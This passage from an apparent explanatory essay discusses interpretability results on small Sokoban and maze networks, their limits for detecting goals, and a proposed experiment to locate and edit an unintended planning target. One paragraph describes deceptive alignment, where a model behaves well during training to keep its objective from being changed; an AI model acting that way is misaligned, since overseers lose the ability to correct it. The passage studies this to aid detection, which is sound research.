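The Sokoban results partly support this scepticism, since even a network that plans well seems to have no compact objective. If larger models are similar, a tool that looks for a goal slot could miss their goals completely. But the results also show that finding a goal slot isn't always necessary for predicting what a network will do. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how the network selects routes and used this to make it choose something its ordinary behaviour would not have suggested. A similar prediction about a larger model might reveal an unwanted preference before the model acted on it.

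The small networks are least informative about deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own objective behaves well during training to keep that objective from being changed. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that such deception requires the model to understand that it is being trained. Nothing in the Sokoban or maze experiments suggests that those networks represent anything about their own training.

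A more informative model organism would combine the Sokoban network's planning with the maze network's tendency to pursue an unintended target. Researchers could train a Sokoban agent on levels where every target is next to a blue wall, then move the targets away from the walls. If the agent's planned routes led to the blue walls, it would be planning towards an unintended target. Researchers could then look for the part of the network that directs plans towards blue walls, change it without altering the network's representation of where the walls and targets are, and check whether the planned routes lead to the targets instead on new boards.
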